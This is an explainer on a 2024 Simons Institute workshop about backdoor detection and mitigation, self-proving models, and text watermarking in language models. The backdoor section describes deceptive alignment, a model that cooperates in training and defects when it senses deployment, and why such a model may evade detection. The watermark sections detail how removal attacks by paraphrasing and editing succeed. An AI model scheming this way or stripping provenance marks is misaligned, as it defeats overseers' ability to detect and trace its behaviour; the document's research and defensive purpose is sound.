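# The Simons Institute workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright in large language models (October 2024)

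## The workshop and its talks on alignment and trust

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2024 it held a week-long workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text that someone with the right key can detect. Speakers discussed how far mathematics, cryptography and law can make these models trustworthy, their text traceable and their use of copyrighted work lawful.

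The workshop was part of the Institute's special year on language models and transformers, the type of neural network these models use. The year opened with a boot camp, where Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University lectured on why attacks on models succeed, according to Class Central's *Challenges in Making LLMs Safe and Robust*. The series continued into 2025 with a workshop on "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs", described in IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025).

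The known list of speakers is incomplete. It comes from twelve recordings in Class Central, a catalogue of online courses. Some entries name only the Institute, but seem to belong to this week because of their subjects and neighbouring catalogue numbers. Scott Aaronson and others spoke on watermarks. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and three computer scientists, Carlini, Cohen and Huang, spoke on copyright. On alignment and trust, the catalogue has lectures by Dawn Song and Jonathan Shafer and two recordings that don't name a speaker, *Formal Backdoor Detection Games and Deceptive Alignment in Machine Learning* and *Self-Proving Models*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, probably gave the talk on backdoor games. He presented the same work that month at an event of the safety organisation FAR.AI, in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*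 (Hilton, 2024), but no record confirms that he spoke at Berkeley.

Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke for 24 minutes on how society should choose its safeguards. According to Class Central's *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Song argued that safe AI needs both technical and social measures, and that science and evidence should guide them.

The other three talks start from the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the list might put 0.95 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the draw produces a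 special token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different days. (Watermarks work by interfering with this draw.)

Training adjusts the network to give good probabilities on average over a large body of examples. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) pointed out that a test may show that a model is right 99% of the time, but it does not show whether the model's answer to a user's particular question is right. The speakers in all three talks looked for guarantees that hold for a single input.

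### Detecting a backdoor as a game

A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model misbehave on a chosen input, called the trigger, and behave normally elsewhere. ARC is interested in backdoors because it worries about models that nobody has sabotaged. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a model that works out whether it is in training, behaves well as long as it is, and stops cooperating when it meets signs that training is over. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. The signs that training is over act as the trigger, and on training data such a model would look almost the same as a sincerely cooperative one, much as a backdoored model looks like a clean one.

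In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a model that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model's parameters. ARC therefore gave the defender an easier task. The defender is given the model and one particular input at the moment of use, and has to decide only whether that input is the trigger.

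Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made this into a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger t from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function g from the same class. It must differ from f at t, and on a random input it may differ from f with probability at most ε.
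4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or g with t. The defender sees the function's full description and must tell which case it is.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess. The attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use a point where they disagree as the trigger. Nothing about the pair would reveal which function had been tampered with. The order of the steps also matters. With functions that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who saw the trigger t before choosing f could put f's 1 at t and g's 1 at another random point. Whether given f or g, the defender would then receive a function with its 1 at a random point, along with a random input on which it almost certainly returns 0, and could again only guess.

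When the trigger is random, whether the defender can reliably win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, functions that return 1 for all numbers above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label one point either way, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time wins with probability 1 − dε, up to a constant factor on dε, where d is the VC dimension. If that probability is below one half, the defender can guess at random and win half the time. Reliable defence is possible exactly when ε is small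 compared with 1/d.

The defender's winning method is to rebuild the function from samples. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output at the input in question. Since f and g differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the sample has at least a 4/5 chance of containing no input where they differ. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. When dε is large, this method fails because the attacker can spread the inputs over d points that the class can label in any way and flip one label, which then looks like any other.

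The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. For classes that a fast algorithm can learn, in the standard "probably approximately correct" sense, the same vote gives a fast defence. But a class can be easy to defend and still hard to learn, and Christiano and colleagues built one out of random functions. They found a more natural example of fast defence in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch that hardly any input reaches has to be long, so the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks before it answers and treat a long path as suspicious. This takes no more time than running the tree once.

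In general circuits, however, which are about as expressive as neural networks, the attacker can change a single output and scramble the circuit so thoroughly that any polynomial-time defender does barely better than chance. This result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions. The construction uses a secret key, though, and a defender who held the key could easily spot the change. Hilton drew the practical lesson that defenders should examine the training data, and the model during training, to catch the backdoor as it is being inserted.

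The analogy with a deceptive model fails because the trigger is random, whereas the cue for a deceptive model to defect would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. ARC concedes that the voting defence seems to exploit this difference. The defence's samples avoid the trigger because the trigger is random, and a replacement model trained from scratch could become deceptive in the same way as the first. The condition on ε is easier to accept, because a model that misbehaved much more often than 1/d would do so during training, and training would remove the behaviour.

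So the positive theorem is weak evidence that anyone could catch a scheming model. The impossibility result doesn't apply directly either, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, but trained networks are hard to interpret even without it. ARC puts more hope in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its output, as the check on decision trees does. These will need some ingenuity even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor at one input, but whose gates each receive every combination of signals at least one time in eight on random data, so a defender watching for unusual signals at the gates would see none when the trigger arrived.

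### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Shafer, a researcher at MIT, gave up on detecting backdoors in machine learning models and tried to mitigate them instead. Class Central lists the 54-minute lecture under the title *Mitigating Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The paper behind it, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), compares the approach to washing one's hands, because soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

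For example, suppose the true function is 3x, and the model is right everywhere except at x = 5, where it returns 100. To get the answer at 5, the defender picks a random number r, say 2, and queries the model at 7 and 2. The difference is 21 − 6 = 15, which is the correct answer, obtained without querying the model at 5. This works because a function of this form satisfies f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), and because the attacker cannot know r in advance. Some values of r give a wrong answer, such as r = 5, where f(10) − f(5) = 30 − 100 = −70. The defender therefore repeats the calculation with several values of r and takes the most common answer.

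Computer scientists developed this kind of self-correction in the 1980s for programs that do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo n, where adding a random number to any input yields a perfectly random input. With real numbers in a bounded region, the shifted point may fall outside the region. Because the attacker chooses x, the shifted point may also land on a corrupted spot more often than a random point would. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x and extrapolate linearly from the model's values there to x. They repeat this many times and take the median.

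Each of the two points, considered alone, must be uniformly distributed over the whole region. A point chosen uniformly along a radius lands within half the radius of the centre half the time, but in a ten-dimensional ball that central zone holds only about a thousandth of the volume. The defender would therefore keep querying a zone small enough for the attacker to corrupt. The paper gives a sampling rule that corrects for this. An older defence, randomised smoothing, has a similar weakness. It averages the model's outputs over inputs close to x, and an attacker who targets x can corrupt the entire neighbourhood with hardly any effect on average accuracy.

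The number of queries does not grow with the number n of input dimensions, and the basic method needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows with n. The method loses precision because errors at the two sampled points grow by a factor proportional to n when the line is extended to x, and within that margin the attacker can still push the answer up or down. A refined version uses some labelled data to cancel any systematic push, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on the line instead of two, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which soon becomes too large to be practical.

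For functions of binary inputs, the defender can clean the whole model at once. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s in some group of bits is odd or even. If every parity that matters has a large weight in the true function, any model that is accurate on average must also contain those parities, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender extracts the list of parities from the suspect model and re-estimates their weights from clean data. Decision trees of depth at most the logarithm of n meet this condition and can be cleaned in polynomial time, whereas theorists conjecture that learning them from random examples alone takes longer than polynomial time.

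All of this requires the defender to know that the true function is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a sum of heavy parities. The inputs must follow a known distribution, uniform in these theorems, and the attacker must not be able to influence the function or the distribution. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled samples. The defender doesn't need to assume anything about the model's inner workings. The method guarantees essentially the same answer at x that a clean model would have given, so the answer may still be wrong.

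These assumptions nearly reverse those of ARC's game, where the attacker picks the original function and the trigger is random. Here the true function comes from nature and the attacker may target any input, which is closer to what a real saboteur would do. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority buying a fraud detector from an untrustworthy supplier. A fraud score could conceivably be close to a shallow decision tree, but the right reply to an open-ended prompt has no known description of this sort. The paper presents its theorems as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models, which seems the right weight to give them for language models.

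### Models that prove their own answers

Where the true function has no convenient structure, a user can still ask for a proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then convince a separate program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. They use the framework of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985. The verifier is a short, fast program that a person has written and shown to work. The model acts as the prover, which may be arbitrarily powerful and need not be honest. A good verifier is complete, meaning that an honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a wrong one except with some small probability s. Soundness holds for every input, a guarantee that average accuracy cannot give.

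Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159, and supplies two coefficients, 1 and −1, as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers (212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53) and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 53. No coefficients could make the verifier accept a wrong answer such as 51, which does not divide 212, so s is zero in this system.

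Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of inputs for which it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. This measure is also an average, and a model can fail to prove a correct answer, but the user learns which answers come with a proof. A model with verifiability β is correct at least β − s of the time, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

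They propose two ways to train such a model. Transcript Learning collects records of an honest prover convincing the verifier and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no such records. The model produces its own attempts, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. For this to work, the model must already succeed occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. A variant of Transcript Learning adds the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm as annotations, which the model writes out before its final proof. The experiments trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and held back 1,000 pairs for testing.

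| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

(The paper's text gives 79.3% for RLVF, but its table gives 78.3%.) A model trained with plain Transcript Learning gets the answer right much more often than it can prove it. RLVF narrowed this gap slowly. It started from a model that could prove fewer than half its answers and took four million training steps, more than a month on a single graphics processor. The annotated runs took about 75 minutes each. The model trained on annotations could also prove answers for pairs of numbers on which Euclid's algorithm takes more steps than the annotations had shown, so it had learned something more general than copying the steps.

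Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges, with a number of samples that grows with the square of the proof's length. They assume that the training objective is concave, so that any local maximum is also a global maximum, but acknowledge that this is not true of deep networks in general. They leave open whether RLVF converges.

The verifier imposes more serious limits. Each task needs its own verifier and, with present methods, its own separately trained model. In principle the approach could cover a very wide range of tasks, since every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof. But someone must first define exactly what a correct answer is. That is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to do it for a fair summary or good medical advice. Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), point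 to the dependence on hand-written verifiers and train the verifier too. This widens the range of tasks, but soundness then depends on what a second network has learned.

Since the workshop, the training half of the idea has become common. Developers of reasoning models use programs to check answers in mathematics and programming and reward the correct ones, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Paradise, one of the inventors of RLVF, describes it as "sort of" adopted in practice. The qualification matters to users because rewards during training raise average accuracy but don't guarantee that any one answer is correct. For that, the model must supply a proof and someone must run the verifier on it. Models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, meet that standard, and Amit and colleagues count them as self-proving models built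 for one proof system.

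## How a watermark is put into generated text and detected

In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, discussed three ways a company could recognise its own model's text. It could log every output, but searching the log for a passage might reveal what other users had asked for. It could train a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing, but such classifiers have flagged parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as machine-written, and the task gets harder as language models get better at imitating people. Aaronson argued for the third method, watermarking, which replaces the random numbers used to choose each token with numbers that only look random and that the company can recompute later with a secret key.

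In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recounts that he worked out the scheme in autumn 2022 and never published a paper on it, though the watermarks that Google and Anthropic now use descend from it. The catalogue's 75-minute lecture *Watermarking of Large Language Models* dates from August 2023, according to an explainer by the law firm Cravath (2023), more than a year before the workshop. At the workshop, other speakers presented schemes that fix the weaknesses of Aaronson's scheme.

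### Choosing tokens with a secret key

The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. For each candidate token i, the program gives the function the last few tokens followed by i and gets back a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gives token i.

Suppose there are two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the function gives them the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. The first token gets 0.3^(1/0.7), about 0.18, and the second gets 0.9^(1/0.3), about 0.70, so the program picks the second. A low probability means a high exponent, so the program picks an unlikely token only if its number is close to 1.

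For someone without the key, each token still appears with the probability the model assigned it. Jeremy Goldwasser gives a short proof in *Watermarking Large Language Models*. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p. Choosing between two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 is therefore equivalent to seeing which of two independent random events, with rates 0.7 and 0.3, happens first. The event with rate 0.7 happens first 70% of the time.

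The detector has the text and the key, but neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). In the example, the chosen token has r = 0.9 and scores 2.3. In text written without the key, r is uniformly random, so each token scores 1 on average and a text of N tokens scores about N in total, with a standard deviation of √N. Watermarked text scores higher because the program tends to choose tokens with a high r.

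How much higher the score is depends on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. A token with probability 1/2 scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average. At probability 1/4, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1. A token that was certain to appear averages 1, as in ordinary text. After "The ball rolls down the", the model gives "hill" a probability above 99%, so the choice of that token leaves almost no trace of the key.

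If every token is an even choice between two options, 100 watermarked tokens score about 150, five standard deviations above the 100 expected of ordinary text. If the average excess per token is only a tenth as large, the same confidence requires 10,000 tokens. Aaronson proved that, in general, the length needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy and with the logarithm of the confidence required. Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype at OpenAI, and Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. A list of prime numbers would carry hardly any signal at any length. Aaronson expects most computer code to carry enough, because programmers can choose variable names and can write either c = a + b or c = b + a.

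The weak point is the window of preceding tokens. Aaronson used runs of five tokens, counting the candidate, so changing one token spoils the scores of that token and the next four. A shorter window would make the watermark harder to remove, but short runs recur more often, and the function returns the same numbers each time. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) asked the model Alpaca-7B for lists, using only the previous token as the window. Each item followed the same comma or line break, so the lists degenerated into repetition. With a window of four previous tokens, some lists were still noticeably repetitive, and replacing a fifth of the tokens would have been enough to escape detection.

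### A key sequence that ignores the text

Rohith Kuditipudi of Stanford University presented the alternative in a workshop lecture, *Distortion-Free Mechanisms for Language Model Provenance*. The company generates a long sequence of random entries once and keeps it as the key. The first token of a response uses one entry, the second uses the next, and so on. In the most robust version, each entry holds a random number for every token in the vocabulary, and the program applies Aaronson's rule to those numbers. A repeated comma no longer causes a problem, because the entry depends only on the token's position.

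If the key is longer than the response, this watermark is distortion-free, meaning that any single output has the same probability, averaged over keys, as under the original model. The program starts each response at a random place in the key so that it doesn't give everyone the same answer to the same question.

The detector isn't given the starting place, so it compares the text with every stretch of the key and keeps the best match. It may skip a token or a key entry for a small penalty in the match score, as programs do when they compare strands of DNA. If somebody deletes the tenth token of a response, the first nine tokens still match the first nine entries, and the rest match the entries from the eleventh onward. A scheme that compared position by position would lose the match after the deletion.

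Because the detector tries so many alignments, even human writing will match some part of the key fairly well. The detector therefore repeats the search with random keys unrelated to the text. If it tries 99 and none matches as well as the real key, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that unwatermarked text would match this well at most 1% of the time. This bound holds for any text written without the key, whatever its style, a guarantee that a trained classifier can't provide.

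In tests on two older models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect the watermark at a p-value of 0.01 from 35 tokens, even after random edits to between 40% and 50% of them. Fifty tokens were enough after machine translation into French or Russian and back. With Alpaca-7B, which was trained to follow instructions, only about a quarter of responses reached the same p-value, though the median response was around 100 tokens long. The Alpaca result is more informative because instruction-following models are closer to what people use. Detection was harder because Alpaca's answers were more predictable. The average probability of the tokens it chose was 0.72, compared with 0.41 for LLaMA and 0.33 for OPT. Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved that no distortion-free watermark can be reliable on text that is predictable enough.

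A rival scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues raises the probabilities of a secret "green" list of tokens, and the detector counts how many green tokens appear. It did better on Alpaca, but largely because it distorted the model's choices and made the responses less predictable.

The fixed key also limits how many different responses a prompt can produce. A key with n entries has only n starting places, so the limit is n, and a user who repeats the prompt should expect a duplicate after roughly √n tries, or about 16 for the 256-entry key used in most of the experiments. A longer key postpones duplicates but takes longer to search. With 10,000 entries, one search by the most robust method took 3.2 seconds on a laptop, and an exact test needs many searches.

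In the second half of his lecture, Kuditipudi asked the same question about models that he had asked about text in the first half. Given the weights of two models (the numbers that training adjusts), can anyone tell whether their developers trained them independently? A company might want to know whether a competitor's "new" model is a disguised copy of its own. Kuditipudi had worked on this with Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and Percy Liang, and their paper, *Independence Tests for Language Models*, came out a few months later, in 2025. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with separate random starts are unlikely to have their internal units in the same order. A copy that someone has trained further tends to keep the original's order. A shared order is therefore evidence that two models are related, and unlike a watermark, it doesn't require the original developer to have planted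 anything.

### Hiding a codeword in the random choices

A distortion-free watermark can still make a model return the same output every time. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model should produce random strings of 0s and 1s, but its watermarked version picks one random string as its key and always returns that string. This watermark is distortion-free because, averaged over keys, each string is as likely as before.

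If a watermark is undetectable, no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original without the key, however many outputs it examines. Any measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently must therefore come out the same for both models. The company doesn't have to check separately that the watermark leaves poems, legal advice and code unharmed.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir built the first undetectable scheme in 2023. Wang (2025) explains in a university lecture, *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, that it resembles Aaronson's but uses a window of varying length. The program starts adding the watermark only once the text contains enough random choices that the same window will almost certainly never occur again. Long windows are easy to break, and the scheme does not survive ordinary editing.

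*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a watermark that is both undetectable and robust, meaning that it survives edits. The workshop included a lecture called *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes with Applications to Watermarking Generative AI*. The catalogue does not name the speaker, who was probably Christ or Gunn.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. For watermarking, the only message needed is "this is watermarked". The program draws a new codeword for each stretch of text and uses it in place of the model's random numbers.

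Christ and Gunn treat the text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. If the codeword's bit is 1, the program writes a 1 with probability 0.6, and if it is 0, the program always writes a 0. Half of the codeword's bits are 1s, so overall a 1 still appears 30% of the time. But the text now agrees with the codeword 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the text can copy the codeword exactly. When it gives one of them a probability of 99%, the agreement falls to 51%. The text therefore differs from the codeword even before anyone edits it, and the code must correct the errors caused by predictable text as well as those caused by editing.

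The key is a list of "parity checks", each a small secret set of positions at which the codeword has an even number of 1s. The detector counts how many checks come out even, which is about half for an unrelated string and more than half for a damaged codeword.

Small checks make the watermark easier to detect, but an attacker can find them by trial and error. If 10% of the bits are wrong, a check on 3 positions still comes out even 76% of the time, while a check on 30 positions does so only 50.06% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of 3 positions, few enough for a computer to try them all on a large collection of outputs, but about 10^23 sets of 10. As a compromise, Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

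Christ and Gunn's argument that the codewords look random relies on an assumption called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). It concerns a hidden string of bits and a long list of clues, each of which gives a random selection of positions in the string and whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If every clue is right, a computer can work out the string easily. If a fixed share of the clues is wrong, no fast method is known, and LPN is the assumption that the odd-or-even answers cannot even be told from coin tosses. Each bit of the codewords is a noisy clue of this kind. Christ and Gunn must also assume that the planted checks stay hidden. This follows from a stronger version of LPN, or from ordinary LPN together with a second assumption about how hard it is to find a planted check.

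Their proof covers random changes, but someone trying to remove a watermark can choose which words to change after studying many earlier outputs. In November 2024, soon after the workshop, *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues) proved that a slightly modified version of the code also withstands this kind of attacker, even when almost half of the bits are changed. Insertions and deletions were still a problem.

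### Insertions and deletions

If an editor replaces one word, one symbol is wrong and the rest stay in place. But if the editor inserts a word at the beginning, every later symbol shifts by one place. The detector then applies each parity check to the wrong positions and misses the watermark, although nearly all of the text is intact.

Christ and Gunn could handle deletions only if the deletions were random and the text was varied enough that its mismatches with the codeword also looked random. Real text doesn't meet the second condition, because each word strongly affects the next. Coding theorists usually deal with deletions by adding markers that help the receiver line up the damaged message. But every codeword would need the same markers, and anyone who collected enough outputs could spot them.

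Noah Golowich of MIT presented a different solution in a lecture that Class Central lists as part of the workshop's series. Golowich and Moitra let each symbol of the text stand for a position in a hidden binary codeword, so that the order of the symbols no longer matters. In a simplified example, the hidden codeword is 011010, with 1s at positions 2, 3 and 5, and the text is 5, 2, 3. An editor inserts a 4 at the front and deletes the 2, which leaves 4, 5, 3. The detector writes a 1 at each position listed in the text and gets 001110, which differs from the hidden codeword in two places, one for each edit. Insertions and deletions in the text thus become substitutions in the codeword, which the binary code can already correct.

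The resulting watermark is undetectable and survives edits to a constant fraction of the text, even if an adversary chooses them. Golowich and Moitra consider this the right standard for robustness because removal attempts can be as simple as replacing 5% of the words with synonyms. Their binary code also relies on a weaker kind of assumption than Christ and Gunn's. It needs a function that looks random on random inputs even though the number of input bits it depends on grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

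The scheme needs a large alphabet because each position in the hidden codeword must have its own symbol, and longer codewords make the scheme more secure. Golowich and Moitra point out that language models already have thousands of tokens, and that a program could treat several tokens as one larger symbol. The model must also spread its probability over much of this alphabet. If 100,000 tokens were all equally likely, the entropy would be almost 17 bits, where one bit is the entropy of a coin toss. The theorem requires the average entropy per symbol to be a constant fraction of the maximum, while typical text has about one bit per word. Grouping tokens increases the entropy of each symbol, but a single edit then corrupts a whole group.

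### Later codes and the entropy limit

In December 2025, Golowich, Moitra, Christ and Gunn, now with Daniel Wichs, published *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, which lists three faults in the earlier codes, including their own. None of those codes could handle insertions and deletions with a small alphabet, and none was safe against an attacker who had the detection key. They also all hid a pattern involving only about log n of a codeword's n positions. An attacker can find that pattern in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is slow but still much faster than cryptographers want.

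The new construction starts from a Reed–Solomon code, which is highly structured, and disguises it by shuffling the positions, relabeling the symbols separately at each position, and adding random errors. The "permuted codes conjecture" is that the result looks random. Christ and colleagues show that all three steps are necessary, since for some codes an attacker can still detect the structure when any two are used without the third. They also prove that a small number of disguised codewords, about log n, are indistinguishable from random strings over a small alphabet. But a watermark needs security over many more outputs, and the conjecture is much newer than LPN.

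If it is true, there is an undetectable watermark that uses a binary alphabet and survives edits to a constant fraction of the text, even when someone who holds the key chooses the edits. A company could then let anyone run the detector without making the watermark easier to remove, though forgery is a separate problem. The fraction may be tiny, because the proven tolerance shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy rate. Halving the entropy rate divides the tolerance by about 128.

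According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), even the 2025 construction needs entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Using a binary code does not avoid this, because encoding each token as 17 bits spreads one bit of entropy over all 17. The paper's own scheme needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. In its basic form, it withstands random substitutions, such as swapping randomly selected words for synonyms.

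| Scheme | Changes it provably survives | Entropy needed per token | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions, up to almost half; random deletions if the text is varied enough | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary | Strong form of LPN |
| Golowich and Moitra | A constant fraction of chosen edits | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary, which must be large | Random-looking functions of few bits |
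| Christ and colleagues | A small fraction of chosen edits, even by someone with the key | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Mazor and colleagues | Random substitutions, up to almost half | About one bit | Strong form of LPN |

Mazor and colleagues can also protect the watermark against a small fraction of chosen edits at low entropy, but only by relying on the permuted codes conjecture. Some of the remaining limits apply to every scheme. Suppose a model writes a long series of words, each equally likely to be "Zero" or "One", so that every word has one bit of entropy. By changing up to half of the words, an editor can turn the output into any of at least half of all possible series. If a detector still recognised the watermark in all of them, it would also flag at least half of the series that people produced by tossing coins.

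## Whether watermarks can work in practice

The robust schemes guarantee detection only if an editor changes less than a certain fraction of the text. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay has no reason to stay below that limit. Researchers have debated since 2023 whether any watermark can withstand someone trying to remove it, though the two main papers in this debate are not among the workshop's known talks.

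### Removal

A weak watermark, as Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define it, withstands only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a tenth of the words. A strong watermark withstands anything an attacker with limited computing power might try, unless the attacker makes the text much worse. By this definition, the schemes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra are weak. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

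1. The attacker can judge how well any given text answers the prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them leads to an essentially random good answer. Mathematicians call this "mixing".

The proof relies on the detector having to avoid false alarms. A person could have written any good answer to a prompt, so the detector must leave nearly all of them unflagged. An attacker can keep changing the text from one good answer to another until the starting point no longer matters. The result is a random good answer, which the detector will almost certainly not flag. The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, gives the example of a student who wants an A and doesn't care about the particular essay. The attacker also needs neither the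 key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

Both assumptions look mild. A model that can write a good essay can presumably grade one, and a watermark already needs a wide choice of good answers, because without one there is no entropy to carry it. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker. They imagine a model so capable that it can satisfy a prompt with enough arbitrary conditions to leave only one good answer, and therefore no room for a watermark.

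They also tried a version of the attack on three watermarks, including Kuditipudi's. The average p-value for Kuditipudi's watermark rose from below 1/5,000 to 0.31, which is no evidence of a watermark. To check quality, they had GPT-4 compare each text before and after the attack, scoring +1 if it strongly preferred the new version, −1 if it strongly preferred the old one and 0 otherwise. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. This is a lenient test, because a slight preference for the old version counts as zero and the average includes only texts on which the attack succeeded.

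Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They generated 270 texts with three watermarks, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One watermark was the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The other two, SIR and Adaptive, also use the meaning of the preceding text. Programs then edited the texts in seven ways, from swapping single words to rewriting whole documents, for up to 1,000 steps.

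To measure mixing, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them, and asked a language model which answer the edited text came from. If the edits had mixed the text thoroughly, the model could only have guessed. It got 98.8% of 4,555 tests right, and stronger models resolved the other 53, so the edits had come nowhere near producing the random answer that the theorem requires. But a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin, since a story can keep its plot after most of its original wording has gone. In the experiments, rewriting sentence by sentence removed the SIR watermark 75% of the time.

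The first assumption, that the attacker can judge quality, was only partly true. Human annotators compared 795 edited texts with the originals. Measured against their judgments, the best automatic judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of good texts it approves. The figure appears as "accuracy" in the paper's abstract.) That judge was too expensive to use at every step, so the attacks used one that scored 69.8%. These attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. Human reviewers found that about 60% of the successful attacks they checked had made the text worse, which lowers the average to 10.5%.

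Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that small edits can turn any good answer into any other while keeping every version in between good. A writer who changed *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would have to write muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject.

The 10.5% figure understates the risk, however, because it averages over all seven kinds of edit, while an attacker would pick the most effective one. After human review, the most effective kind succeeded 18% of the time against Adaptive, 23% against the green list and 49% against SIR. The reviewers were ten volunteers, who saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and edit. The automatic judges are also old now, and the paper acknowledges that cheap reasoning models might judge well enough to sustain an attack.

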